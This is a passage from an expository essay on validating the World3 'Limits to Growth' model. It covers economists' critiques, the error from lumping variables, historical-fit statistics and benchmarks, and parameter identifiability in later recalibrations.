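Other economists accepted the arithmetic of World3 but objected to what it left out. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, argued in 1973 that World3 came close to assuming the collapse. Spodek reprints long passages of his essay in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book*. No single equation in World3 produces the overshoot, but Solow thought it followed almost at once from three premises: the stocks are finite, the economy uses them up at an increasing rate, and nothing slows consumption gradually as exhaustion approaches. He said the overshoot was built in "by assumption, and by implausible assumptions at that".

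Solow argued that World3 lacked a price system, which would slow resource use. In the model, when output per head is $1,600, each person uses 7 units of resources a year whether 95 percent of the resources remain or 5 percent. In a market, a scarce metal becomes expensive, so buyers use less of it and engineers look for substitutes. Carl Kaysen, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, also raised the issue in an interview for Oltmans (1973), *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*, a Japanese collection of opinions on the book. He said adjustment through prices was the most important elementary piece of economics the model left out.

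How much this matters depends on how early prices rise. World3 contains a kind of cost signal, the extraction share, but with doubled resources it stays low until most of the stock is gone. A price that only followed the cost of mining would stay flat for decades and then rise sharply, too late to be a useful warning. Prices rise early only if the owners of the ore foresee the shortage and hold some back to sell later. Solow did not claim that they always would, and he allowed that private responses might be too slow or based on faulty information.

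The New York Review of Books made a similar point against Kaysen, who had written that the function of prices was to allow smooth transitions. Copper cost about $2,000 a ton in London in December 1973, more than $3,000 the following April, and about $1,500 by the end of 1974. Speculation caused some of this movement. One year of price swings is weak evidence about whether prices guide investment over thirty years, but it does count against assuming that the adjustment will be smooth.

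Solow's complaint about pollution was almost the reverse. Pollution has no price in the real world either, because a factory can dump waste without paying for the damage. He wanted governments to tax it, and cited an estimate that a serious clean-up would cost about 2 percent of US national income by 2000, compared with 1 percent in 1970. The 1972 team ran scenarios with pollution control, but the modellers had to switch it on, because the model's society did not start cleaning up in response to worsening pollution.

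Nordhaus restated the objection in terms of substitution. An input is "essential", in his usage, if each unit of output needs some minimum amount of it, however much of everything else is available. World3 treats natural resources this way and rules out continuing technical progress, and Nordhaus showed that a much simpler growth model with those two features also declines. He then changed both features. In the new version more labour and capital can always make up for fewer resources, and technology improves steadily. Labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 20 percent, and land and resources 10 percent each. Output per person then grows as long as

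technical progress > 0.2 × population growth + 0.1 × yearly decline in resource use

The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources, which do not grow with the population. With population growing at 1 percent and resource use falling by 0.5 percent a year, the threshold is 0.25 percent. Technical progress in developed countries has historically been 1 to 2 percent, well above the threshold.

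This is a strong objection, but Nordhaus's equation should also face an extreme-conditions test. It makes output proportional to resource use raised to the power 0.1, so cutting resource use to a thousandth only halves output, and cutting it to a millionth still leaves a quarter. Hardly anyone would believe that an economy could produce that much with a millionth of its fuel and metal. The realistic degree of substitution over the next century lies somewhere between World3's, which is too low, and this equation's, which is too high, and neither side had measured it.

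In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus grants that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario was impossible, since a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". The argument is ultimately about how much substitution is possible and how fast technology improves, and checking World3's equations for internal consistency cannot answer either question.

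### Unlike things in one total

Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and the environment, went through the model's code line by line and thought its lumped variables were the main fault. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, Smil objects that "nonrenewable resources" combines liquid oil, which is fairly limited but easy to replace, with phosphate rock, which nothing can replace but exists in immense deposits.

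Lumping resources into one variable can make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic, so showing that the variable is crude is not enough to show that the forecast is too pessimistic. Suppose the world uses one unit a year of each of two resources, with 50 units of one in the ground and 450 of the other. Lumped together, they last 250 years, but separately the scarce one runs out in 50. If nothing can replace it, the lumped model puts the trouble 200 years too late. If a cheap substitute exists, running out of the scarce resource hardly matters. World3 allows free substitution among all the resources in its total, which tends to make its forecast more optimistic, but none between that total and anything outside it, which tends to make the forecast more pessimistic.

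Smil (2005) argues in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that one rate of generation and one rate of absorption cannot describe even the sulphur dioxide from a power station, let alone every pollutant from lead to radioactive waste. The gas may come down within minutes on a field that benefits from the sulphur, or travel 1,000 kilometres and acidify a lake. Smil also criticises a table that raises the death rate two to six times as pollution goes from 20 to 45 times its reference level, pointing out that death rates fell steeply in the twentieth century while many pollutants increased.

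Some of Smil's criticism does not apply to World3. The table appears to come from Forrester's *World Dynamics*, and the World3 team chose a milder curve. World3's pollution variable also covers only long-lived pollutants, so it excludes sulphur dioxide. The fall in death rates cannot refute the claim that pollution kills, because medicine and food improved over the same period. Nordhaus made the same kind of mistake with birth rates. Smil's criticism that the numbers are arbitrary is stronger, since nobody has observed a world with 20 times as much pollution.

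But long-lived pollutants differ among themselves, and this can do more damage than the sulphur example suggests. Imagine two of them, one lasting 10 years on average and the other 100. Factories emit equal amounts of each, and emissions grow by 3 percent a year. For either pollutant,

yearly change in stock = emissions − stock ÷ lifetime

After a long period of steady growth, the stock also grows by 3 percent a year, so the yearly change is 0.03 × stock. Putting this into the equation and solving for the stock gives

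stock = emissions ÷ (0.03 + 1 ÷ lifetime)

The divisor for the short-lived pollutant is 0.13, so its stock is 7.7 times its yearly emissions. The divisor for the long-lived pollutant is 0.04, so its stock is 25 times its yearly emissions. The two stocks add up to 32.7 times the yearly emissions of either pollutant.

Now a modeller lumps them into a single pollutant with twice the emissions. To give the same total, its lifetime has to satisfy

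2 ÷ (0.03 + 1 ÷ lifetime) = 32.7

which gives a lifetime of about 32 years. The lumped model then matches the true total exactly, in every year, for as long as the growth continues. No measurement of the total could reveal a problem.

When emissions stop, each stock decays exponentially, so after *t* years a fraction e^(−*t* ÷ lifetime) remains. At that moment, the short-lived pollutant makes up 24 percent of the total and the long-lived one 76 percent. After 50 years, less than 1 percent of the short-lived pollutant and 61 percent of the long-lived one remain, so the true total is 0.24 × 0.007 + 0.76 × 0.61, or 47 percent of the original. The lumped model gives e^(−50 ÷ 32), or 21 percent.

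| Years after emissions stop | Lumped model, % of stock left | True total, % of stock left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 73 | 78 |
| 50 | 21 | 47 |
| 100 | 4 | 28 |

During steady growth the mix of the two pollutants stays constant, so one average lifetime is enough. Once emissions stop, the short-lived pollutant disappears and the rest lasts much longer than the average. Lumping the two can therefore be harmless during growth but badly wrong during decline. The error also emerges slowly, because the lumped and two-pollutant versions both lose about 3 percent in the first year after emissions stop. After ten years they differ by only five percentage points, which is probably less than the uncertainty in any proxy for world pollution.

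Real emissions do not grow at a constant rate, so the error from lumping is slightly easier to detect. If growth slowed to 2 percent and stayed there, the lumped total would end up about 6 percent too low, which is still a small difference to find in poor data.

In this example the lumped model is too optimistic about recovery. This doesn't show whether World3 is too optimistic, because in World3 nature also absorbs pollution more slowly as pollution builds up, which has the opposite effect. A modeller could find out by splitting the variable into a few classes and running both versions through a decline.

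### One module at a time

The World3 team did some of its testing one sector at a time. After first trying to work on everything together, it assigned each sector to one or two senior researchers, and agreed what information each sector would pass to the others and which historical trends those links had to match. Each group then built and tested its own sector, with the other sectors' variables supplied as external inputs. According to *Groping in the dark*, the model worked immediately when the team recombined the sectors, though some were better developed than others. The team was still testing against the record of growth, so a sector with the pollutant problem would have passed these tests.

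A module faces a harder test when specialists elsewhere have a better model of the same thing. Climate is the obvious case. A simple climate module shares the weakness of the lumped pollutant if it gives carbon dioxide a single lifetime, and Nordhaus did exactly this in an illustration in *Lethal Model 2*. Suppose catastrophe strikes when the air holds 600 billion tons of carbon more than it naturally would. With a lifetime of 120 years, nature removes 600 ÷ 120, or 5 billion tons a year at that level. About two thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year for ever, against 6 billion at the time. If even a small part of the carbon stayed for good, no constant rate of emissions would be safe for ever. (Nordhaus offered the sum only as an illustration and said that nobody had shown its premises to be realistic.)

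Dietz, Rezai and colleagues (2021), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, tested the climate modules of working IAMs against the models that climate scientists use, comparing how much warming follows a pulse of carbon dioxide, and when. Bourany (2022), in reading-group slides on the paper, lists DICE, FUND and PAGE among the IAMs, and CMIP5, a large international comparison of climate models, among the benchmarks.

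Most of the economists' modules warmed far too slowly after the pulse. Few included a carbon-cycle feedback that the working paper *Are Economists Getting Climate Dynamics Right and Does It Matter?* (2020) describes, in which oceans and forests absorb less carbon dioxide the more they have already absorbed and the warmer the climate gets. In a module without this feedback, they keep absorbing it at the same rate however much people emit.

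To find out whether the errors mattered, Dietz and colleagues changed the climate model but not the representation of the economy. The best path of emissions changed significantly. Both errors made the recommended carbon price too low, and the delay also made the result depend too heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future harm.

The discount rate matters more when damage comes later. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage. If the damage comes after 10 years, it is worth $91 today at a discount rate of 1 percent and $74 at 3 percent, which is less than a fifth lower. If it comes after 50 years, it is worth $61 at 1 percent and $23 at 3 percent. Economists have argued for years about the discount rate in DICE and similar models, and some of that disagreement seems to have come from a fault in the climate module.

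CESifo's summary under the same title reports the opposite error in some of the economic models, which overestimate warming and so give the false impression that the world cannot meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. Slow warming may be part of the reason here too, because in a module that responds slowly, much of the warming from past emissions is still to come even if emissions stop tomorrow.

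The test compares models with other models, so its reliability depends on the climate science behind the benchmark. That science is strong enough to make the result convincing, and IAM builders can act on it because they can replace a climate module without rebuilding the economic part of the model. Demographers could probably check World3's population sector in much the same way. But no such benchmark exists for World3's curve for how much a hundredfold rise in long-lived pollution shortens lives, because no one has ever had the data to build one.

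## Measuring how well a model matches the past

Anyone can compare World3's output with the historical record, although no one has a better pollution curve to compare with the model's. Barlas puts this comparison last, after the tests of the equations. For a long time, system dynamics modellers plotted the simulated curve next to the real one and asked readers to judge by eye whether the two were close enough. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, warned that economists found this naive and proposed some standard statistics to go with the graphs.

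Sterman thought matching past data was a weak test of a model, because quite different equations can fit the same data. Sterman still considered the test necessary, because reviewers will dismiss a model that fails it.

### Three measures and one example

Suppose a model agrees with the data at first and then keeps growing while the real series slows down.

| Year | Data | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
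| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 116 | 120 |
| 15 | 120 | 130 |

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, scored World3 with three measures that later comparisons have kept. The simplest is the gap in the last year for which data exist:

value difference = (model − data) ÷ data

Here that is 10 ÷ 120, or about 8 percent. Turner also compared how fast the two series were moving at the end, over the last five years:

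rate-of-change difference = (change in model − change in data) ÷ change in data

The model rose by 10 and the data by 4, so the result is 6 ÷ 4, or 150 percent. A figure below −100 percent means the model and the data moved in opposite directions.

The normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD) uses the whole period:

NRMSD = √(average of the squared gaps) ÷ average of the data

The gaps are 0, 0, 4 and 10. Their squares average 29, and the square root of 29 is 5.4. Dividing that by the average of the data, 111.5, gives an NRMSD of about 5 percent.

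Turner's tolerances were 20 percent for the value, 50 percent for the rate of change and 20 percent for the NRMSD. The model in the example easily passes on value and NRMSD but fails badly on the rate of change, which matters most for judging where the series is heading. The rate of change is also the most erratic measure. If the data had risen by only 1 in the last five years and the model by 3, the difference would be 200 percent, although the two curves would look almost the same.

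### Splitting the error

None of these measures tells a modeller what kind of mistake the model is making. Sterman therefore recommended the Theil statistics, which split the average squared gap into three parts:

average squared gap = (mean of model − mean of data)² + (spread of model − spread of data)² + 2 × (1 − *r*) × spread of model × spread of data

Spread here is the standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between the two series. The first term is bias, a constant gap between the curves. The second is unequal variance, which appears when one curve is a stretched version of the other, for example because its trend is steeper. The last term, which Sterman called unequal covariation, is the error that remains when the two series have the same average and spread but their points do not line up, as when a cycle comes at the wrong time or the data contain noise.

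In the example the three terms are 12.3, 13.3 and 3.4, which add up to 29. Bias and unequal variance make up 88 percent of the error, so the model has a systematic fault. If most of the error had been in the last term, a modeller could reasonably have attributed it to noise.

Sterman applied the method to a model of energy and the American economy that started in 1950. Its typical error for private investment was high, at 11.7 percent, but nearly 90 percent of the squared error was unequal covariation and only 2 percent was bias. Actual investment swings with the business cycle, which the model left out on purpose, and the simulated curve ran through the middle of the swings. Net energy consumption had a smaller typical error, 9.7 percent, but about two thirds of the squared error was unequal variance. The model assumed that a constant 80 percent of primary energy reached the user. The actual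 share fell from 88 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 1977 as electricity spread, so simulated consumption grew too fast.

Sterman also excused this error, arguing that it would not change which policies worked best. He may be right, but a run with falling efficiency would have tested that claim. The model's purpose is a much stronger excuse for omitting the business cycle, because the modeller had excluded the cycle beforehand.

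Turner and Branderhorst do not report this split for World3. Noise can probably explain little of the difference between the model's curves and the world totals they use for comparison, because the curves and most of the totals are smooth.

### Proxies, and how carbon dioxide became "pollution"

Censuses and registers give fairly good figures for population, births and deaths. For most other World3 variables, a tester has to choose a proxy and scale it, because no statistical office publishes figures in World3's units. Turner set most of the series equal to the model's value in 1970, while Branderhorst used 1990. Scaling removes any error in the level at that date, so the comparison tests only what happened afterwards.

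Turner looked for a pollutant that comes from industry or farming, spreads around the globe, lasts for decades and harms living things. Heavy metals, radioactive waste and ozone-depleting chemicals partly qualified, but their records were too short, not global, or not in a usable form, so Turner used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. World3 has no pollution in 1900, so Turner subtracted that year's concentration, about 300 parts per million (ppm), from the later figures.

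Carbon dioxide rose 13 percent between 1970 and 2000, from about 326 ppm to 370 ppm, but its excess over 300 ppm rose by a factor of 2.7, from 26 ppm to 70 ppm. Pollution in BAU rose by a factor of about 3.1. The table gives the gap for different choices of zero.

| Concentration counted as zero pollution | Growth of the proxy, 1970 to 2000 | BAU above the data by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 ppm (Turner) | 2.7 times | 15% |
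| 297 ppm (Branderhorst) | 2.5 times | 23% |
| 280 ppm (before industry) | 2.0 times | 58% |

If Turner had used 297 ppm, BAU would have missed the 20 percent tolerance for pollution. Neither figure is wrong, and they differ by 3 ppm.

Using carbon dioxide as the proxy for pollution also conflicts with World3's assumption about how much harm pollution does. In World3, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by 10 percent. If pollution means carbon dioxide in excess of 300 ppm, which was 26 ppm in 1970, that level corresponds to a concentration of 40 × 26 + 300, or 1,340 ppm. Turner notes that a doubling of the concentration to around 560 ppm may already bring dangerous climate change. Branderhorst's thesis also concludes that World3's damage factor is too low for carbon dioxide. The proxy can therefore support the model's pollution levels, but it undermines the model's estimate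 of the harm they cause.

Branderhorst added discarded plastic as a second proxy for pollution. BAU's pollution is 64 percent too high compared with carbon dioxide and 20 percent too low compared with plastic. The two proxies differ by a factor of two, even though Branderhorst scaled both to the model in 1990. The plastic series also appears to be a yearly amount, whereas pollution in World3 is a stock. A stock and its inflow rise at the same rate during steady growth, so this mismatch would not show until growth stopped.

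Services per person caused a similar problem. Turner used literacy rates and electricity consumption, and by 2000 the two were about 20 percent apart. Literacy cannot rise above 100 percent, so it has to flatten even if schools keep improving. Branderhorst replaced them with an index of schooling and the shares of world income spent on education and on health. Shares can also miss growth. If incomes double and a share stays the same, services per person double but the proxy does not change. These proxies probably understate growth in services, which favours the scenario with the least growth.

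### Thirty years of data

Turner compared the BAU, CT and SW scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000, leaving out earlier years because the World3 team had used them to calibrate the model. The table gives the percentage difference between each scenario and the data in 2000. Positive numbers mean the model was above the data, and ranges cover different proxies or estimates.

| Variable | BAU | CT | SW | BAU, rate of change |
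| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 | −15 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 | 80 to 415 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 | 25 to 470 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 | −30 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 | 80 |

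BAU clearly matched the data best of the three scenarios, with an NRMSD below 20 percent for every variable except the death rate. A popular claim held that the book had predicted collapse before 2000 and had therefore already failed, but this was wrong, because the economy was still growing in 2000 in all of the book's scenarios.

It is less clear how much the result supports the model. CT and SW assume policies that the world did not adopt. In CT, for example, society recycles three quarters of its materials, doubles crop yields and cuts the pollution it generates to a quarter of the 1970 rate. BAU's better fit to the data therefore mainly confirms that people carried on roughly as before. Turner acknowledged that the comparison was "as much a test of the scenarios as it is of the model". He did not include a run that kept BAU's assumptions about behaviour but started with a larger stock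 of resources, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

The resource data could not have shown which scenario fit best. Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only energy, with a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules originally in the ground and a high one of 150,000. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and people had used roughly 10,000 to 20,000 exajoules by 2000. That left 76 percent of the resources on the low estimate and 91 percent on the high one. The BAU scenario lies about 5 percent below the low estimate, CT matches the high one, and SW falls in between.

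Turner argued that the match gives the model "a degree of validation" because its sectors are so interconnected that a serious flaw in one would cause errors in the others. The population figures are a counterexample. BAU's population in 2000 was almost exactly right, but its birth rate was 15 percent too high and its death rate 40 percent too high. The world then had about 22 births and 9 deaths per thousand people, so the model overestimated each by a little over three per thousand, and the errors cancelled. A forecast of collapse depends on how the death rate responds to hardship, and the death rate was BAU's poorest match.

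In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), Turner extended most of the series to 2010 and again found that BAU matched them most closely, although carbon dioxide was rising somewhat more slowly than pollution in the model. Turner also noted that growth in industrial output per person was slowing, as it does in BAU before the peak. But growth would slow in the same way if output were about to level off. Turner called the agreement "not a complete validation" because the main inputs and the thresholds still needed checking.

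### Ten variables and four scenarios

Branderhorst's journal article used newer data, the 2004 version of the model and a fourth scenario, BAU2. It also covered human welfare and the ecological footprint, bringing the total to ten variables. Branderhorst took the measures and tolerances from Turner's work, which strengthens the study because the limits were not chosen to suit its results.

Since some of the ten variables have several proxies, there are 17 series for each scenario. Branderhorst also counted how often each scenario was the closest fit. To qualify, a scenario had to be closer than the others and within the tolerances on both the end-of-period measures and the NRMSD, for at least one proxy. Tied scenarios each got a point. No scenario qualified for two of the variables. The first two rows below count figures exactly on the limit as within it.

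| | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series within 20 percent on value, out of 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Series within 50 percent on rate of change, out of 17 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Times closest | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Times closest, leaving out four-way ties | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Nearly every series passes on value, but fewer than half pass on rate of change. Branderhorst attributes this to some real series having barely moved in the last five years, which makes the measure divide by a very small number. That could explain a large figure such as the 593 percent for BAU's ecological footprint, but not why other figures are negative. The figure for food per person is −342 percent in BAU and below −100 percent in all four scenarios, so food was falling in every version of the model while it was rising in the world. In BAU the same is true of welfare and of one of the two proxies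 for industrial output. In these cases the model and the data disagree about the direction of change, which is what claims about behaviour modes describe.

The measure is also unstable. Between the thesis and the article, the value difference for BAU's death rate changed only from 12 to 15 percent, but the rate-of-change difference went from −109 percent, a clear failure, to −12 percent, an easy pass.

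CT and BAU2 have a small lead in the counts, but because of ties the four scenarios share 20 points for only eight variables. Branderhorst reports that the scenarios tied on resources and on the plastic proxy for pollution, and by the published figures the death rate must have been another four-way tie. Without those three variables, BAU wins only on services, where the proxies favour it. CT and BAU2 share the points for population, births and industrial output, and differ only on welfare. CT won that point because its rate of change was off by 40 percent, inside the limit, while BAU2's was off by 62 percent. Branderhorst warns that a single new year of data could reverse this.

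The scenarios were too close together for the comparison to separate them. For population, the value differences are −6 percent for BAU, −5 for BAU2, −5 for CT and −11 for SW. All four are within the 20 percent tolerance, which corresponds to about 1.6 billion people in 2020. Data can favour one hypothesis over another only to the extent that their predictions differ. In the 2004 version, BAU2 ends in collapse and CT in mild decline, but the two hardly differ before 2020.

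The 1972 scenarios Turner used diverge earlier, so the data could better distinguish between them. Branderhorst also repeated that comparison with newer data, and BAU no longer led. BAU had three closest fits, CT four and SW one, compared with six, three and one in Turner's 2014 results. CT led despite overestimating industrial output per person by 66 to 107 percent and food by 67 percent. The tally counts only closest fits, so a scenario can lead it while being far off on half of the variables.

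In the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022), Branderhorst recalls headlines that simplified the research into proof that the world was on the brink of collapse. The same piece says that the data align closely with the scenarios "for now", because the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, yet it treats this accuracy as a reason to take World3's dynamics seriously. The late divergence removes most of the support for that argument.

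### Beating a simple rule

Sceptics have also objected that extending the trends in straight lines might have matched the data just as well. If so, the fit gives no reason to believe the forecast of a sudden downturn, which straight lines cannot produce.

Forecasters check this with a naive benchmark, a simple rule such as "the recent trend continues" or "nothing changes". The skill score compares the two errors:

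skill = 1 − model's error ÷ benchmark's error

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the rule scores 0, and a model worse than the rule has a negative score. Suppose the data in the example at the start of this section had risen by 8 in the five years before year 0. Continuing that trend gives 100, 108, 116 and 124, with a typical error of 2.2. The model's typical error was 5.4, so its skill is about −1.4, even though its NRMSD of 5 percent looked excellent.

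Neither Turner nor Branderhorst calculated a benchmark, but a rough one is easy to calculate for population. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people, and the population was growing by 2.1 percent a year. Continued growth at that rate gives 6.9 billion in 2000, 13 percent above the true figure of 6.1 billion, and BAU is far more accurate. Adding 78 million people every year, the increase in 1970, gives 6.0 billion, which is about as accurate as BAU. Whether BAU beats the benchmark therefore depends on which rule a sensible person would have picked in 1970, so testers should fix the benchmark, like the tolerance, before they see the result.

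For resources, the rule can be even simpler and assume no change from 1970. On Turner's low estimate, the share remaining fell from 87 percent in 1970 to 76 percent in 2000, so the rule's error is 14 percent. BAU's error is about 5 percent, which gives a skill of roughly 0.7. On the high estimate, the share fell only from 96 to 91 percent. The rule's error is then about 5.5 percent and BAU's is 25 percent, which gives a skill of about −3.5. Whether World3 has any skill here therefore depends on how much coal there was to begin with.

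These scores leave out one strength of World3, which is that it produces all its variables together, from their effects on one another, while a straight line has to be fitted to each series separately. But World3 has about 400 parameters, and eight straight lines need only sixteen, two for each line.

Branderhorst states that the measures, combined with a look at the graphs, are meant to test World3 as a tool for analysing "general global dynamics", not for making point predictions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that population was 6 percent off, but a weaker one to the objection that a straight-line trend may fit as well. The record mostly shows steady growth, the one dynamic that World3 and a straight-line trend share. An equally good fit up to 2020 does not count against World3, which projected growth until about then, but it is not evidence for a collapse either.

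## Adjusting many parameters to a few curves

Turner and Branderhorst compared World3 with historical data without changing the model's constants. Calibrating the constants by computer almost always improves the fit, because each one that can vary gives another way to change the shape of a curve. But a better fit only shows that the new constants are right if the data contain enough information to determine them, and a few smooth curves often don't.

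### Two ceilings, one record

The logistic curve, a much smaller model than World3, shows the difficulty. It describes something that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling:

yearly growth = *r* × size × (1 − size ÷ ceiling)

Suppose a population starts at 0.1. One modeller thinks the ceiling is 10 and sets the growth rate *r* to 0.03. Another thinks the ceiling is 20 and sets *r* to 0.0291.

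| Year | Ceiling 10, *r* = 0.03 | Ceiling 20, *r* = 0.0291 | Second relative to first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.42 | −3% |
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0% |
| 150 | 4.8 | 5.7 | +19% |
| 200 | 8.0 | 12.6 | +57% |

The two curves stay within 3 percent of each other for the first hundred years, so nobody whose data are off by 5 percent could tell which modeller was right. A 3 percent cut in the growth rate is enough to compensate for doubling the ceiling. Even a curve with no ceiling, growing at a constant rate of 0.0283, stays within 6 percent of the first one for a century, then reaches about 29 in year 200. All the data come from a period when the population is below a fifth of either ceiling, so the ceiling has little effect on them.

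A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. In *Think before you fit*, a guide for biologists, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a parameter can be unidentifiable. If two values of a parameter give exactly the same output, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable, and even unlimited perfect data could not separate them. If the outputs differ, but by too little for the available data to reveal, the parameter is practically unidentifiable. The ceiling in the example is structurally identifiable because the two curves are never quite the same, but a century of ordinary data cannot determine it in practice. Modellers use the term equifinality when different parameters, or even different structures, match the same data about equally well. BAU and BAU2 come close to equifinality up to 2020.

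Poor identifiability does not always matter. Either logistic curve would do for predicting the population in year 105. But Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter that is unimportant in the data used for fitting can become critical for predictions outside that data. The ceiling is one such parameter, as are most of the limits in World3.

### Constants that work only as a product

Some of World3's constants are unidentifiable even in principle. WorldDynamics, a re-implementation that lists the equations of the 1974 technical report, gives the yearly pollution from industry as

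industrial pollution = resource use × persistent fraction × emission factor × toxicity

The three constants are 0.02, 0.1 and 10. None of them appears in any other equation on the list, so only their product, 0.02, affects a run. Changing them to 0.04, 0.1 and 5 would give an identical run. Data on pollution may help estimate the product, but not the separate factors.

Food has the same problem:

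food = yield × arable land × fraction harvested × (1 − processing loss)

World3 assumes that farmers harvest 70 percent of the land and that 10 percent of the food is lost afterwards, which gives a factor of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. If they harvested 97 percent and lost 35 percent, the factor would still be about 0.63. A record of food alone would fit both pairs of values equally well, so telling them apart requires figures for harvested land or waste.

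### Sixteen parameters and eighteen years

In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) recalibrated World3-03 to six data series for 1995 to 2012: population, birth rate, life expectancy, industrial output, service output and arable land. They had no accurate data on total resources or persistent pollution, so they did not try to recalibrate the limits, and they did not run the model past 2012. They pointed out that the world has not yet been through an overshoot to calibrate against.

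They started from Scenario 2 (BAU2) and kept the model's structure, apart from a few scaling and correction factors. Of the 59 parameters, they set aside 15 by switching off resource depletion and pollution, and another five by updating values directly, such as the starting number of people in each age group. They then dropped every parameter that had little effect on the fit to the six series. They sorted the remaining 16 into economic, agricultural and social groups and calibrated one group at a time, repeating the cycle until the output converged on the data.

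The screening was sensible, because a search can assign any value to a parameter that has no effect. But 16 parameters are still a lot to fit to six smooth series over 18 years, which each contain little more than a level and a trend, or about twelve numbers in total.

The economic results looked plausible. Industry needed 3.64 units of capital for each unit of yearly output instead of 3, which Pasqualino and his colleagues interpreted as a sign of more investment in clean and efficient technology than Scenario 2 assumed. Service capital was over 70 percent more productive than in the scenario and received twice the investment. With so many services, the model would have overestimated life expectancy, so they added a correction factor that cut the effect of services on health almost by half. They justified it on the grounds that finance, which does little for health, makes up much of the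 modern service sector. This may well be true, but the factor would have absorbed any other error in the link between services and health just as easily.

One of the scaling factors converts World3's 1968 dollars into 2005 dollars. The calibration put it at 7.19, while American inflation over the period gives 5.61. The team justified the gap by citing higher inflation in poorer countries, though no global inflation figure exists. But the calibration could also vary the initial stock of industrial capital. A conversion rate of 5.61 with 28 percent more capital gives the same initial industrial output, so the level of output could not show which combination was right.

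For food, they used outside statistics on wasted cereals, roots, fruit and other foods, counting meat seven times because it takes more land. This gave an estimated loss of 32 percent, which they raised to 35 percent to allow for crops such as cotton. Their calibration put the harvested fraction of land at 0.68. Together these give a factor of 0.44 instead of World3's 0.63, so yields have to be over 40 percent higher to deliver the same food. They conclude that technology has raised food production more than Scenario 2 assumed, but acknowledge that their new estimate of losses may explain this.

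Pasqualino and colleagues ran the calibration twice, once with the limits switched off and once with resource depletion and pollution as in Scenario 2. Both versions converged on the data with nearly the same economic parameters. The team treated this as a check on robustness, which it is for those parameters, but it also means that 18 years of data were not enough to distinguish a world with World3's limits from one without them. Some of the social delays differed between the runs. The time that health services take to have an effect, for example, was 25 years without limits and 21 with them. The team said that its method could not settle the values of these parameters, and it asked others to check whether the calibration had overfitted, that is, adjusted the parameters to chance features of the data.

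### Thirty-five parameters and fifty years

In their 2023 article, Nebel and colleagues adjusted the resource and pollution parameters too, and ran the model forward to 2100. They let a search change 35 of World3-03's parameters, leaving out already observed quantities such as the population in 1900. They compared the output with eight data series covering the last fifty years, or thirty for services.

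Three of the series (population, human welfare and the ecological footprint) could be compared with the model directly. The other five are in different units from the model's, so the team compared yearly growth rates. Carbon dioxide was the proxy for pollution, fossil fuel consumption for resource use, and an education index for services. Comparing growth rates avoids scaling each proxy to the model in some base year, but it discards all information about levels. If World3 produced twice as much pollution in every year, its growth rates and score would be the same.

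The search then went as follows:

1. Start with the parameters of BAU2.
2. Take one parameter and try 60 values between 50 and 150 percent of its current value, running the whole model each time and leaving the other parameters alone.
3. Do the same for each of the other parameters.
4. Keep the set with the lowest total error and start again from there, with a narrower range around the best value, or a wider one if the best value lay at the edge.
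5. Stop when the error hardly falls any more or after a fixed number of rounds.

The total error is a weighted average of the eight NRMSDs, with more weight on series the team considered more accurate. It fell steeply in the first 20 rounds and then flattened. The table gives the weights and the error for each series.

| Series | Weight | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
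| Population | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Published total | | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |

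The total error is 18 percent lower than in BAU, but three of the eight series fit worse. The errors for food and resources rose a little, and the error for welfare doubled. About 85 percent of the weighted improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services, which the team had given the lowest weight because their data were the least reliable. These series had large errors to begin with, so a search that minimizes only the total error could reduce it most by fitting them better.

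The scores for growth rates also mean something different from the others. An NRMSD of 1 for food means that the typical error is as large as the average growth rate. A prediction that food per person would never grow would score at least 1, and only slightly more if real growth was steady. All three versions of the model score about 1 on food, so they are probably not much better than that prediction. Five of the series give only growth rates, not levels, so the data contain even less information than their number suggests. A level and a trend for three series and an average growth rate for five make 11 numbers. Allowing each curve one bend raises the count to 19, still far fewer than the 35 adjusted parameters.

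### Reading the fitted values

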